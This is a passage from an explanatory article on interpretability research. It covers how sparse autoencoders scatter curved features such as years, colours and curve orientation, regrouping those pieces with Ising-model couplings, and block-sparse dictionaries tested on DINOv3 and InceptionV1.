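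The researchers found dilution in real activations. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64, 128 or 256 items active at once, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each of several known curves, they selected the most useful items one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the curve. The fit kept improving well after the number of items exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately and still scatter one quantity across many items.

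When the inputs were years, some items were active for every year ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade. This could reflect how Llama splits years into tokens, much as the repeated digits in Gemma's years produced extra bands in its similarity matrix. An experimenter who saw only the last-digit items might not guess that they belong to a curve.

To find the curve, the experimenter has to regroup the items. Grouping them by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss a curve. For example, four items spaced at right angles around a circle have cosine similarities of 0 or −1 with one another, although they all describe the same quantity.

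Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which items are active together. They set *s*ᵢ to 1 if item *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The *h*ᵢ account for how often each item is active overall. A positive *J*ᵢⱼ means that two items tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. Either sign can indicate that two items belong to the same curve.

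In a comparison of five measures on items for colours, weekdays and temperature, these couplings and the probability that one item is active given that another is active separated the three families best. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test was small, using only the three most useful items for each family. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because items that respond to several things at once blur the pattern.

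### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another solution is to build the dictionary from small subspaces from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this a block-sparse featurizer in *Structuring Sparsity*. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of contributions from a few blocks, each with several directions. Two of its three versions keep the *k* largest contributions and set the others to zero, while the third shrinks every contribution and removes the small ones. None of the versions applies a ReLU to individual coordinates, because that would confine each block to a wedge of its subspace and cut off part of a circle.

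The length of each active block's contribution measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block gives the feature's value. A curve lets the activation vector itself separate intensity from value in the same way. PCA within the block shows whether the values form a line, a loop or something else, and nobody has to name the quantity beforehand.

On artificial sums of known shapes, the three versions reconstructed each shape from its best-matching block with an average *R*² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary SAE. This comparison favours the blocks because the data exactly satisfy the assumption built into the blocks. If the score also allows the SAE only one direction per shape, the SAE must score low, since a single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle.

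A fairer comparison is how many bits each method needs to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits list which entries are active. With 10,000 blocks of three directions and 16 active blocks, the list takes about 168 bits. An SAE with the same 30,000 directions and 48 active items needs about 511 bits, because each item must be listed separately. Blocks also have drawbacks, such as having to specify every coordinate inside an active block. For DINOv3, an image model, Fel and colleagues found that the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and below the SAE's at every dictionary size they tried.

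They then returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A single block of 16 dimensions stayed active for curves at every orientation and contained the whole loop. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and its 180° rotation, which could explain why some of the known neurons respond at two opposite orientations.

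Fel and colleagues conclude that the separate detectors are an artefact of looking for single directions. This is persuasive for the SAE items but less so for the neurons, because neurons are built-in parts of InceptionV1 and the next layer receives their individual outputs. A network can represent orientation on one loop and still compute with pieces of that loop. The argument is stronger for a language model's residual stream, which has no such built-in parts, but the trained networks in this study all analyse or generate images.

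Fel and colleagues also report that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. They allowed up to 16 dimensions per block and measured the stable rank, which is the total squared size of the contributions divided by the part along the largest component. The average levelled off near three. Stable rank gives little weight to small components, so it can understate how many dimensions a rippled curve occupies. If each harmonic of the InceptionV1 loop divides its variance equally between its sine and cosine, the largest component holds 29.5% of the total and the stable rank is about 3.4, even though the first three harmonics alone occupy six dimensions.

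An experimenter who chose blocks of three dimensions on this basis would split such a curve and lose some of the ripples that help to distinguish neighbouring values. A larger block may instead combine two unrelated quantities, because reconstruction always improves as blocks grow. A point in that block would then have several coordinates that vary independently, which the separability test of Engels and colleagues could detect.
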